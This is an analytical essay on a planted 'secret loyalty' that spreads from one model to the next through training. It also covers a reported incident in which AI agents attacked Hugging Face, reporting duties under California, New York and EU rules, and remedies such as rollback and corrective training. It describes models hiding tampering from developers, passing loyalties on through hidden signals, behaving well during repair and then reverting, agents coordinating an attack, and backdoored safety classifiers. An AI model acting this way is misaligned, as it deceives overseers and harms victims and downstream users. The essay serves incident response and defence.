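On 26 May, other OpenAI agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had exposed online, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI excludes this from the incident because it happened in unrelated research work and nothing connects it to the July break-in. That is reasonable if an incident is defined as a chain of causes, but less clearly so if it is defined as what one developer's agents do to one victim.

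OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 had joined the attack. The scope covered events from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's planned fixes. A short summary by Greenblatt (2026) gives the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, which omits the first eleven days.

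Hugging Face defined the incident by what reached its own systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. A victim can usually see only what reaches its own systems. The second company in the engineer's case would see even less, because its model may show no trace of where a loyalty came from.

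The limits mattered most for the question of whether training contributed to the model's behaviour. OpenAI reports that the internal model mainly responsible for the break-in had trained while the unintended message board existed, so training may have taught it to look for other agents or rewarded it for doing so. A lineage investigation would examine this possibility, but the outside investigators could not, because the earlier training incidents were out of scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour goes back to particular training runs. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

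A reader who commented on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. Wijk and colleagues were more positive. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them more data. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

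In the engineer's case, the company could determine whether outsiders saw misuse or misalignment by choosing the dates of the records it shared. Outsiders would find her tampering if they received only the records from her time there, but with only Model 4's records they would find a misaligned model and might never hear of her.

### What California and New York require

Reporting laws also have to say what counts as an incident. California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists four kinds:

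1. Somebody accesses, modifies or takes a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

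A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four kinds of incident in almost identical words. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the current version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

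The tampering with Model 1 fits unauthorised modification best, even if the engineer had authority to work on the model. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification "by internal or external parties", so changes made by an insider can plainly count. The injury condition is harder to meet. If the company discovered the tampering while Model 1 was still in the laboratory and nobody had come to harm, it would have nothing to report under this heading.

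Model 3 fits deception better, as long as Model 2 hid its tampering from the company. The law doesn't limit deception to models that act on their own initiative, so it could also cover Model 1 secretly carrying out the engineer's order. Of the four categories, only deception can require a report before anyone is harmed. But the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a loyalty that mostly promotes a testing method might not meet that standard. If the loyalty passed through hidden signals, Model 2 may have deceived nobody, in which case the company would have nothing to report until somebody was hurt.

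Model 4's case could fall into several reporting categories at once. If the flaw it concealed in another system leads to an injury, the company could describe this as a loss of control, which neither law defines, or as a delayed result of the engineer's unauthorised modification. The case might also count as deception, but SB 53 excludes deception that appears only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the audit that revealed the loyalty was probably such an evaluation. To report deception, the company would therefore need evidence from the ordinary work of Model 4 or Model 3.

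A company that sees the case only as misuse might consider unauthorised modification, find that nobody was hurt and file nothing, while one that sees it as misalignment is more likely to consider deception. The laws don't let companies choose between the four categories, because an incident is reportable if it fits any one of them, but a company that has settled on a label may not check the others. New York's law also explicitly leaves large developers free to assert that someone else may be responsible for the harm, and the company would probably say this about the engineer.

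Whether the company counts one incident or several could also matter. The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion applies to a single incident, so harm from Model 3's two products and from Model 4 might reach it only when combined. In New York, large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that reported nothing might have committed one violation or several, depending on whether the lineage is one incident.

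The reporting deadlines run from discovery, so the age of the tampering doesn't matter. California allows 15 days. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both allow only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Both also provide for a form that gives "the date" of the incident, which implies a single day. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

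Other duties in SB 53 apply even when there has been no incident. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send the state a summary, normally every three months. These developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that found the loyalty in Model 4 before it had harmed anybody might therefore have to change what it tells the state, even with no incident to report.

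### What the European rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to comply with the Act, explains how this applies to these models.

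The code adds a serious cybersecurity breach to the Act's list and gives the theft of model weights and cyberattacks as examples. Under its glossary, such examples are not exhaustive, so tampering with Model 1 could count as a breach even if nobody is hurt. The code also defines insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, which strengthens the argument. Both the engineer's tampering with Model 1 and Model 2's tampering with Model 3 would then be breaches by an insider, whichever label the company preferred. A company could object that the Act makes harm part of the definition and that a code can't add to it. If the objection succeeds, a loyalty that has harmed nobody is at most a near miss. Under the code, companies are expected to keep data on near misses but not to report them separately.

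Signatories have five days to report a serious breach after learning that their model was involved. They have two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

The code handles a long incident better than the American laws. It requires reports to give start and end dates, or the best approximation, and the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to the incident. For Model 4, that chain goes back to the engineer if the company knows about her. If it doesn't, it only has to report what it knows, as the law firm act legal notes in its summary, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The root cause can wait for a later report, so the company doesn't have to decide within days whether the incident was misuse or misalignment.

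Under the code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the risks. The engineer's dismissal and death do not resolve it. Until the incident is resolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks, and the final report is due 60 days after resolution. The code leaves it to the company and the regulators to decide whether the measures must include withdrawing or rebuilding every affected model.

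| | California and New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1: the engineer tampers with it | Unauthorised modification, if it results in death or injury | Arguably a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Model 3: Model 2 makes it loyal | Deception, if it materially raises catastrophic risk; loss of control, if it causes death or injury | Arguably a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Model 4: still running after her death | As for Model 3, and perhaps unauthorised modification if someone is hurt | As for Model 3; unresolved until the company acts |
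| Deadline for the first report | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Incident report due before anyone is hurt | Only for deception | Only if tampering alone counts as a breach |
| Duty to warn the second company | None | None |

### Who tells the second company

The second company can't reasonably test its model for loyalty to the engineer until someone tells it about her, and none of these rules requires anyone to do that. California and New York require a report to the state, but they exempt those reports from their public records laws and publish only anonymised annual summaries. Officials may pass the reports to other parts of government, but neither law provides for passing them to another company. The second company may not have to report incidents itself, because both laws cover only models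 trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The EU code comes a little closer to requiring a warning. Its transparency chapter requires signatories to give downstream providers the documentation they need within 14 days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But downstream providers are companies that build someone else's model into their own products, so the rule would not cover the second company, which only trained its model on text. Documentation is also not a warning, and the code's incident rules encourage other companies to send information to the developer and the regulator but do not require the developer to send any back.

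The first company may not know that the second one used its product. To find out, it would have to search its customer records for accounts that bought an unusual amount of text, and a company that had broken the terms of service might have hidden its purchases. A public notice would reach everybody, but anyone who had found the password would also learn from it what the password was for.

*AI Integrity* proposes that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where AI developers and national security agencies share information about threats. The centre could tell its members in confidence the engineer's name and which versions of Model 3 were affected. This would help the second company only if it was a member and the first company was willing to report a loyalty that had not yet hurt anybody.

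## How the choice of remedy changes

Reporting the loyalty does not remove it. The company still has Model 4, the three older models it came from and perhaps a Model 5 in development, and it has to decide what to do about each.

### What each label suggests

A company that calls the case misuse will look for the person responsible, remove her, close the access she used and ask a prosecutor to charge her. If it calls the case misalignment instead, it will retrain or withdraw Model 4, audit the goals of the related models and change how it trains their successors.

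| Remedy | After her dismissal | After her death |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tamperer | Already done, and the loyalty spread anyway | Nothing left to do |
| Close the access she used | Stops the next insider, and may stop someone who finds her password | Same |
| Punish her | Might deter colleagues, or persuade her to explain what she did | Impossible |
| Retrain the affected model | Works as well as the training does | Same, but nobody can say exactly what to train out |
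| Withdraw the affected model | Stops the harm from the copies the company runs | Same |
| Audit the related models | Works, and she can still help | Works, without her help |
| Change how successors are trained | Can stop the spread | Same |

The company had carried out the main remedy for misuse before Model 2 started work on Model 3, possibly without knowing why it was needed. The other remedies for misuse are still worth having, since a colleague with the same permissions could do what the engineer did, but they do nothing about Models 2, 3 and 4.

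Withdrawal also won't remove customers' copies if one of Model 3's two products was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that a provider can't enforce its safeguards on everyone who holds the weights. The company can ask those customers to stop using the model, and some of them will.

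### Banerjee's five reasons without the engineer

Banerjee gives five reasons for thinking that planted loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment. All five start from the fact that a person planted the loyalty, but only some depend on that person still being around.

A method for planting a loyalty might come with a method for finding it. Defenders could copy the attacker's procedure on a model of their own, study the marks it leaves and look for the same marks in other models. They couldn't do this for an accidental goal, which has no procedure to copy. The attacker also needs a way to check that the planting worked, and defenders might discover that check. Banerjee makes only the weak claim that such a detection method is possible, not that it is likely.

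The engineer's own check was presumably her password. She could hand it over after her dismissal, or describe what she did to Model 1, but once she is dead the company has only her notes and its own records. Her procedure would also show only what tampering did to Model 1. Model 2 found its own way of making Model 3 loyal, which may have left different traces. But the company now knows that Model 4 is loyal, so it can test a detection method there before relying on it for Model 3's other products. It could do the same if the loyalty had arisen by accident, so the ability to test a detection method no longer distinguishes a planted loyalty from an accidental one.

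Watching only what people type to automated researchers is the first of the five remedies to fail, because nobody typed anything to make Model 3 loyal. From then on the company also has to watch what models do to one another, a harder task that monitoring human messages was supposed to make unnecessary. The company may still be able to prove what the woman who planted the loyalty ordered, if it kept her old messages. If her niece types in the password, the company will again have a human message to catch.

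Banerjee also points out that a loyalty in one company's models probably won't appear in another's, so models from several companies can check each other's work. This may not work against misalignment, because alignment is hard for every company and their models might all fail together. He allows two exceptions: an attacker who infiltrates every company, and a company so far ahead that no other company's model can check its own. The engineer's death doesn't weaken this reason, because she can't infiltrate another company afterward.

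Her loyalty might still get there through text from Model 3, which is a third exception. Within the lineage, if one model has the loyalty, the others almost certainly do too. If the company asked Model 3 to check Model 4, it would be asking one loyal model to report another. The checker has to come from outside the lineage, and anyone who buys models from several companies to compare them should ask whether one was trained on another's output. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments buy from several vendors and get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate.

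His next reason is that defenders have to catch each principal only once, and can then rerun training with more confidence. He admits that this works less well against a foreign state. The engineer's death means she can't try again, but it does nothing about existing copies. Whether the company should be more confident about the next training run depends on what does the training.

The short list of possible principals remains the most useful tool, and it gets shorter. Before the audit, the company might have had to test for loyalty to hundreds of current and former insiders. Now that it has found the loyalty in Model 4, it can test its other models for loyalty to the insider who planted it. This makes the search faster but not reliable, since Lamerton and Roger found that even auditors who knew the principal usually missed the loyalty. A model whose loyalty has decayed into a preference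 for her testing method would also pass any test built around her name, so the company should test for that preference too. It also shouldn't assume that she was the only person who tampered with its models, since others could have gotten in the same way.

### Rerunning the training with affected models

Suppose the company establishes that the engineer planted the loyalty, confirms that she is dead, and trains a replacement for Model 4 exactly as it trained Model 4. Model 3 would then help train the replacement and could pass the loyalty on to it, although by Banerjee's reasoning the company should expect a clean model.

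Model 3 might write some of the training text, filter the rest and supply the reward signal, and it could pass the loyalty on through any of these tasks. It might also run the tests and summarise the results for the staff who approve the release, which would give it a chance to conceal the loyalty. It could also pass the loyalty on without trying to, because text it writes for an unrelated purpose could carry the loyalty as hidden signals.

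Companies that have handed much of their training to models are the most exposed to this problem, and they will also find it hardest to rerun it without them. Banerjee's confidence in rerunning is justified if people do the work, or if the models that help come from outside the lineage.

The same problem affects the investigation. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), an industry guide, suggests using AI tools to analyse the trail an incident leaves, but warns that attackers can target those tools too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* mentions an experiment in which researchers used a few dozen poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens another model's inputs and outputs. The classifier still did its normal job well enough that testers might not have noticed. A company that rebuilds with clean models but relies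 on an affected one to check the result could therefore miss problems that remain.

Excluding affected models would be expensive for a company whose agents write most of its code. It could ask staff to do more of the work by hand, use its own models from before the tampering, or rent a competitor's. Each would be slower or more awkward than using Model 3, which is by now very good at the job.

### Going back to a model from before the tampering

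The cleanest starting point is a model the engineer never touched. Ordinary computer security has a similar remedy, restoring a backup made before the attack. The Coalition for Secure AI advises companies to roll back models after an incident and to retrain them if the incident involved the training data. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, includes principles on tracking assets and on documenting data and models. According to AI News, it also requires recovery plans for restoring a "known good state" after someone compromises a model.

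In the engineer's case, it is hard to know which copy is clean. If the company's records show that she changed Model 1 in March, a copy from February looks safe, but she may have made an earlier attempt that nobody recorded. The company also needs clean data to train that copy further, and by the time of the audit its data stores are full of text that Models 1 to 4 wrote. If nobody recorded which model wrote what, the staff can't remove that text, and a model rebuilt from the February copy could pick up the loyalty again.

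*AI Integrity* proposes that a company save copies of the model throughout training, sign them cryptographically, log every change to the data and record which model produced each piece of model-written training text. The company should keep these records in storage that nobody can rewrite, which protects them from Model 2 as well as from the engineer. Banerjee and Aarne concede that saving everything would take an enormous amount of storage, and that training never runs quite the same way twice, so auditors can't simply repeat a run to see whether they get the same model.

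A signature proves that a file hasn't changed since somebody signed it, but not that the model was clean at the time. If the company signed Model 1 the day after the engineer finished implanting the loyalty, the signature would be valid even though the model contained the loyalty.

Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking where a model came from before testing what it does because, as quoted by Help Net Security, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes an experiment in which changing fewer than ten neurons gave a model a backdoor that standard safety tests missed. AI agents could find suspicious changes in the weights, but the researchers said that reliable detection requires comparing them with the original weights. Microsoft now recommends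 comparing each saved version of a model with the version it is supposed to derive from.

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, objects to the proposal to have AI agents do the auditing. He points out that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs, and that catching experimental changes doesn't show that an auditor would catch an attacker who had planned for the audit.

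Comparing weights would also help less with the engineer's tampering than with the kind Microsoft studied. Ordinary training changes most of the weights a little, so a large change to a handful of them stands out. If she planted the loyalty through training, the changes would probably look like those from any other training. The comparison could then confirm that the February copy is still what the company saved in February, but it couldn't show which later changes had made Model 1 loyal.

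Each new generation increases the work the company loses by going back to an earlier model. When it has only Model 2 to replace, it loses a few months of work. By Model 4 it loses three generations of models, although it keeps what its staff have learned in the meantime, apart from anything they learned from biased comparisons of testing methods.

### Training the loyalty out

Corrective training is much cheaper, because the company keeps Model 4 and trains it further to remove the loyalty. Microsoft's guidance on responding to AI incidents explains that in ordinary software, engineers can find the faulty code and fix it, which proves that the fault won't happen again. A model may answer the same prompt differently at another time, and no single line of code causes a bad answer. If the model passes the company's tests after corrective training, that doesn't prove the loyalty is gone, because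 Model 4 also passed many tests before the audit, while it still had the loyalty.

The most encouraging result comes from Huang and colleagues, whose cleaning method works even if the defender doesn't know what the attacker planted. The defender adds a second hidden behaviour and then trains it away, which in their tests nearly always removed the unknown one too. When both behaviours responded to the same type of cue, the original attack never survived intact. But the method was tested on backdoors with definite triggers, which the engineer's loyalty lacks.

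Other methods depend on the trigger more directly. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), the defender has neither the original model nor the training data but does know the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in blanks. It trains the compromised model to respond to prompts containing the trigger as it already does to ordinary ones. This works only if the backdoor is inactive without its trigger, so the researchers tested 100 prompts without the trigger in each of their settings. With one kind of attack, the planted behaviour appeared in at most 4% of them, apart from one result of 18%, which the researchers attributed to that model's ordinary willingness to comply with harmful requests.

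An always-on loyalty is never dormant, so Model 4 can't serve as its own clean teacher. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open question whether anyone can remove a loyalty without knowing its trigger. If Banerjee is right that attackers will train models to protect their loyalties, Model 4 may also behave well during the repair and return to its old behavior afterwards.

### What the remedies cost in an invented example

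If the loyalty would do 100 units of harm by surviving, the expected total for each remedy is the remedy's own drawbacks, in the same units, plus 100 times the chance that the loyalty survives it.

| Remedy | Cost | Chance the loyalty survives | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective training | 1 | 20% | 20 | 21 |
| Clean rebuild, without affected models | 10 | 2% | 2 | 12 |
| Rebuild assisted by affected models | 10 | 15% | 15 | 25 |

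All the figures are invented, and nobody has measured these chances for a loyalty, but they show how a rebuild can be worse than corrective training. The assisted rebuild costs ten times as much, and the loyalty is nearly as likely to survive it. Even if help from affected models made the assisted rebuild free, the help would not be worth having, because its expected harm of 15 alone is more than the total for the clean rebuild.

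The ranking of remedies depends on whether the loyalty can still reach new models, because the 100 units of harm include harm from later models. If the company had taken Model 4 off all training work, thrown away the text it wrote and planned to retire it within the year, the harm might be 30. The totals would then be 7 for corrective training, 10.6 for the clean rebuild and 14.5 for the assisted one, so corrective training would be the best choice. With these costs and chances, the clean rebuild is better than corrective training only when the harm is above 50.

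The calculation is the same whether the company calls the case misuse or misalignment, but knowing about the engineer can change the result. If her name and testing method helped staff aim the corrective training better, and this cut the loyalty's chance of survival from 20% to 10%, the total would drop to 11, slightly better than the clean rebuild. A company that had settled on misalignment and never looked for a person would miss that reduction.

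The choice also depends on whether the person who planted the loyalty still has access. Suppose she does, and there is a 50% chance that she plants it again after any successful repair. Corrective training then leaves a 60% chance of a loyal model and the clean rebuild a 51% chance, so each has a total expected cost of 61 units. The company would spend nine more units on the clean rebuild for no overall gain, so it has to lock her out first.

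### Three questions that choose the remedy

The company can choose a remedy by asking three questions about its situation:

1. Can anyone still direct the models?
2. Can the loyalty still spread?
3. Does a clean earlier model exist?

If someone can still direct the models, the company should end that person's access before it repairs anything. That person could be the engineer in her first year, a colleague she told, or her niece with the notebook. The models learned the password in training, so the company can't reset it in the usual way and has to keep it from reaching any loyal model still in service.

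If the loyalty can still spread, the company should stop using every affected model for training work and set aside the text those models wrote. This is urgent, takes fairly little effort, and doesn't require knowing who planted the loyalty or why. If the loyalty can't spread, corrective training may be enough.

If a clean earlier model exists, the company can rebuild from it without using the compromised lineage. If none does, it could train a new model from scratch on data that predates Model 1, or repair Model 4 as well as it can and then treat it as untrustworthy. Banerjee and Aarne recommend treating a model this way when nobody can verify its integrity. They call the approach AI control, and it means giving the model narrow tasks in an isolated environment and checking what it does.

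While the engineer is still employed and Model 2 has just become loyal, the answer to all three questions is yes. The company should lock her out, stop Models 1 and 2 from training anything, and rebuild from a copy that is only a few months old. After her dismissal, the answer about directing the models becomes no, so the company can skip the lockout, but the rest of the remedy stays the same. Her death doesn't change the answers unless she left the password where somebody could find it. By then the copy from before the tampering is very old, if the company kept it.

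The origin of the loyalty still matters in one respect. Suppose Model 1 had become loyal by accident, perhaps because a flawed reward taught it to please the chief executive. The company could go back to a copy from before that happened and rebuild without affected models, but if it used the same reward, it might well get the same loyalty. In the actual case the engineer planted the loyalty, so once the company has removed her changes, it can reuse the rest of its training process. Banerjee's argument that catching a principal once is enough holds only to this extent. Before restarting, the company needs to know whether a person or its own process made Model 1 loyal, and the answer doesn't depend on what it calls Model 4.

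### Which team, which budget and which law

The best objection to choosing a remedy by answering three neutral questions is that someone has to take charge of an incident, and the label usually determines who. A case labeled misuse probably goes to the security team, which can close accounts, examine a former employee's files and call the police, but may have no say in what trains Model 5. A case labeled misalignment goes to alignment researchers, who can stop a training run but would have no legitimate reason to read the engineer's old messages.

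The budget for a remedy depends on which team handles the incident. If the security team handles it and has five units to spend, it will choose corrective training because it can't afford a clean rebuild. The rebuild would cost nine units more and prevent 18 units of expected harm, but the team would pay the extra cost, while most of the harm would fall on customers and on whoever trains the next model.

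Different laws apply too. The Coalition for Secure AI lists American reporting rules for critical infrastructure, finance and health records, breach notification laws in all 50 states, and European rules for critical infrastructure, financial institutions and personal data. It counts an attack on a model's integrity as a breach, so a company that calls the engineer's tampering an attack may have to meet reporting deadlines that it would overlook if it called Model 4 misaligned. A prosecutor would also want Model 1 kept exactly as she left it, while a team that considers the model dangerous may want to delete it.

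The objection accurately describes how companies work, and a bad label could easily lead to a bad remedy. But some of the conflict is avoidable. The prosecutor can use an isolated copy of Model 1 as evidence, and people developing detection methods can use it as a test case. The Coalition recommends response teams that include AI engineers, data scientists and lawyers as well as the usual security staff, and reviews that look for systemic improvements rather than someone to blame. Such a team can take Model 3 off training work on the first day and leave the label to the lawyers, who may need it within a few days for some of the reports.

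The budget is harder to fix because the company would have to set aside money for a rebuild before it knew whether it would need one. No company is publicly known to have had to rebuild a model for this reason.
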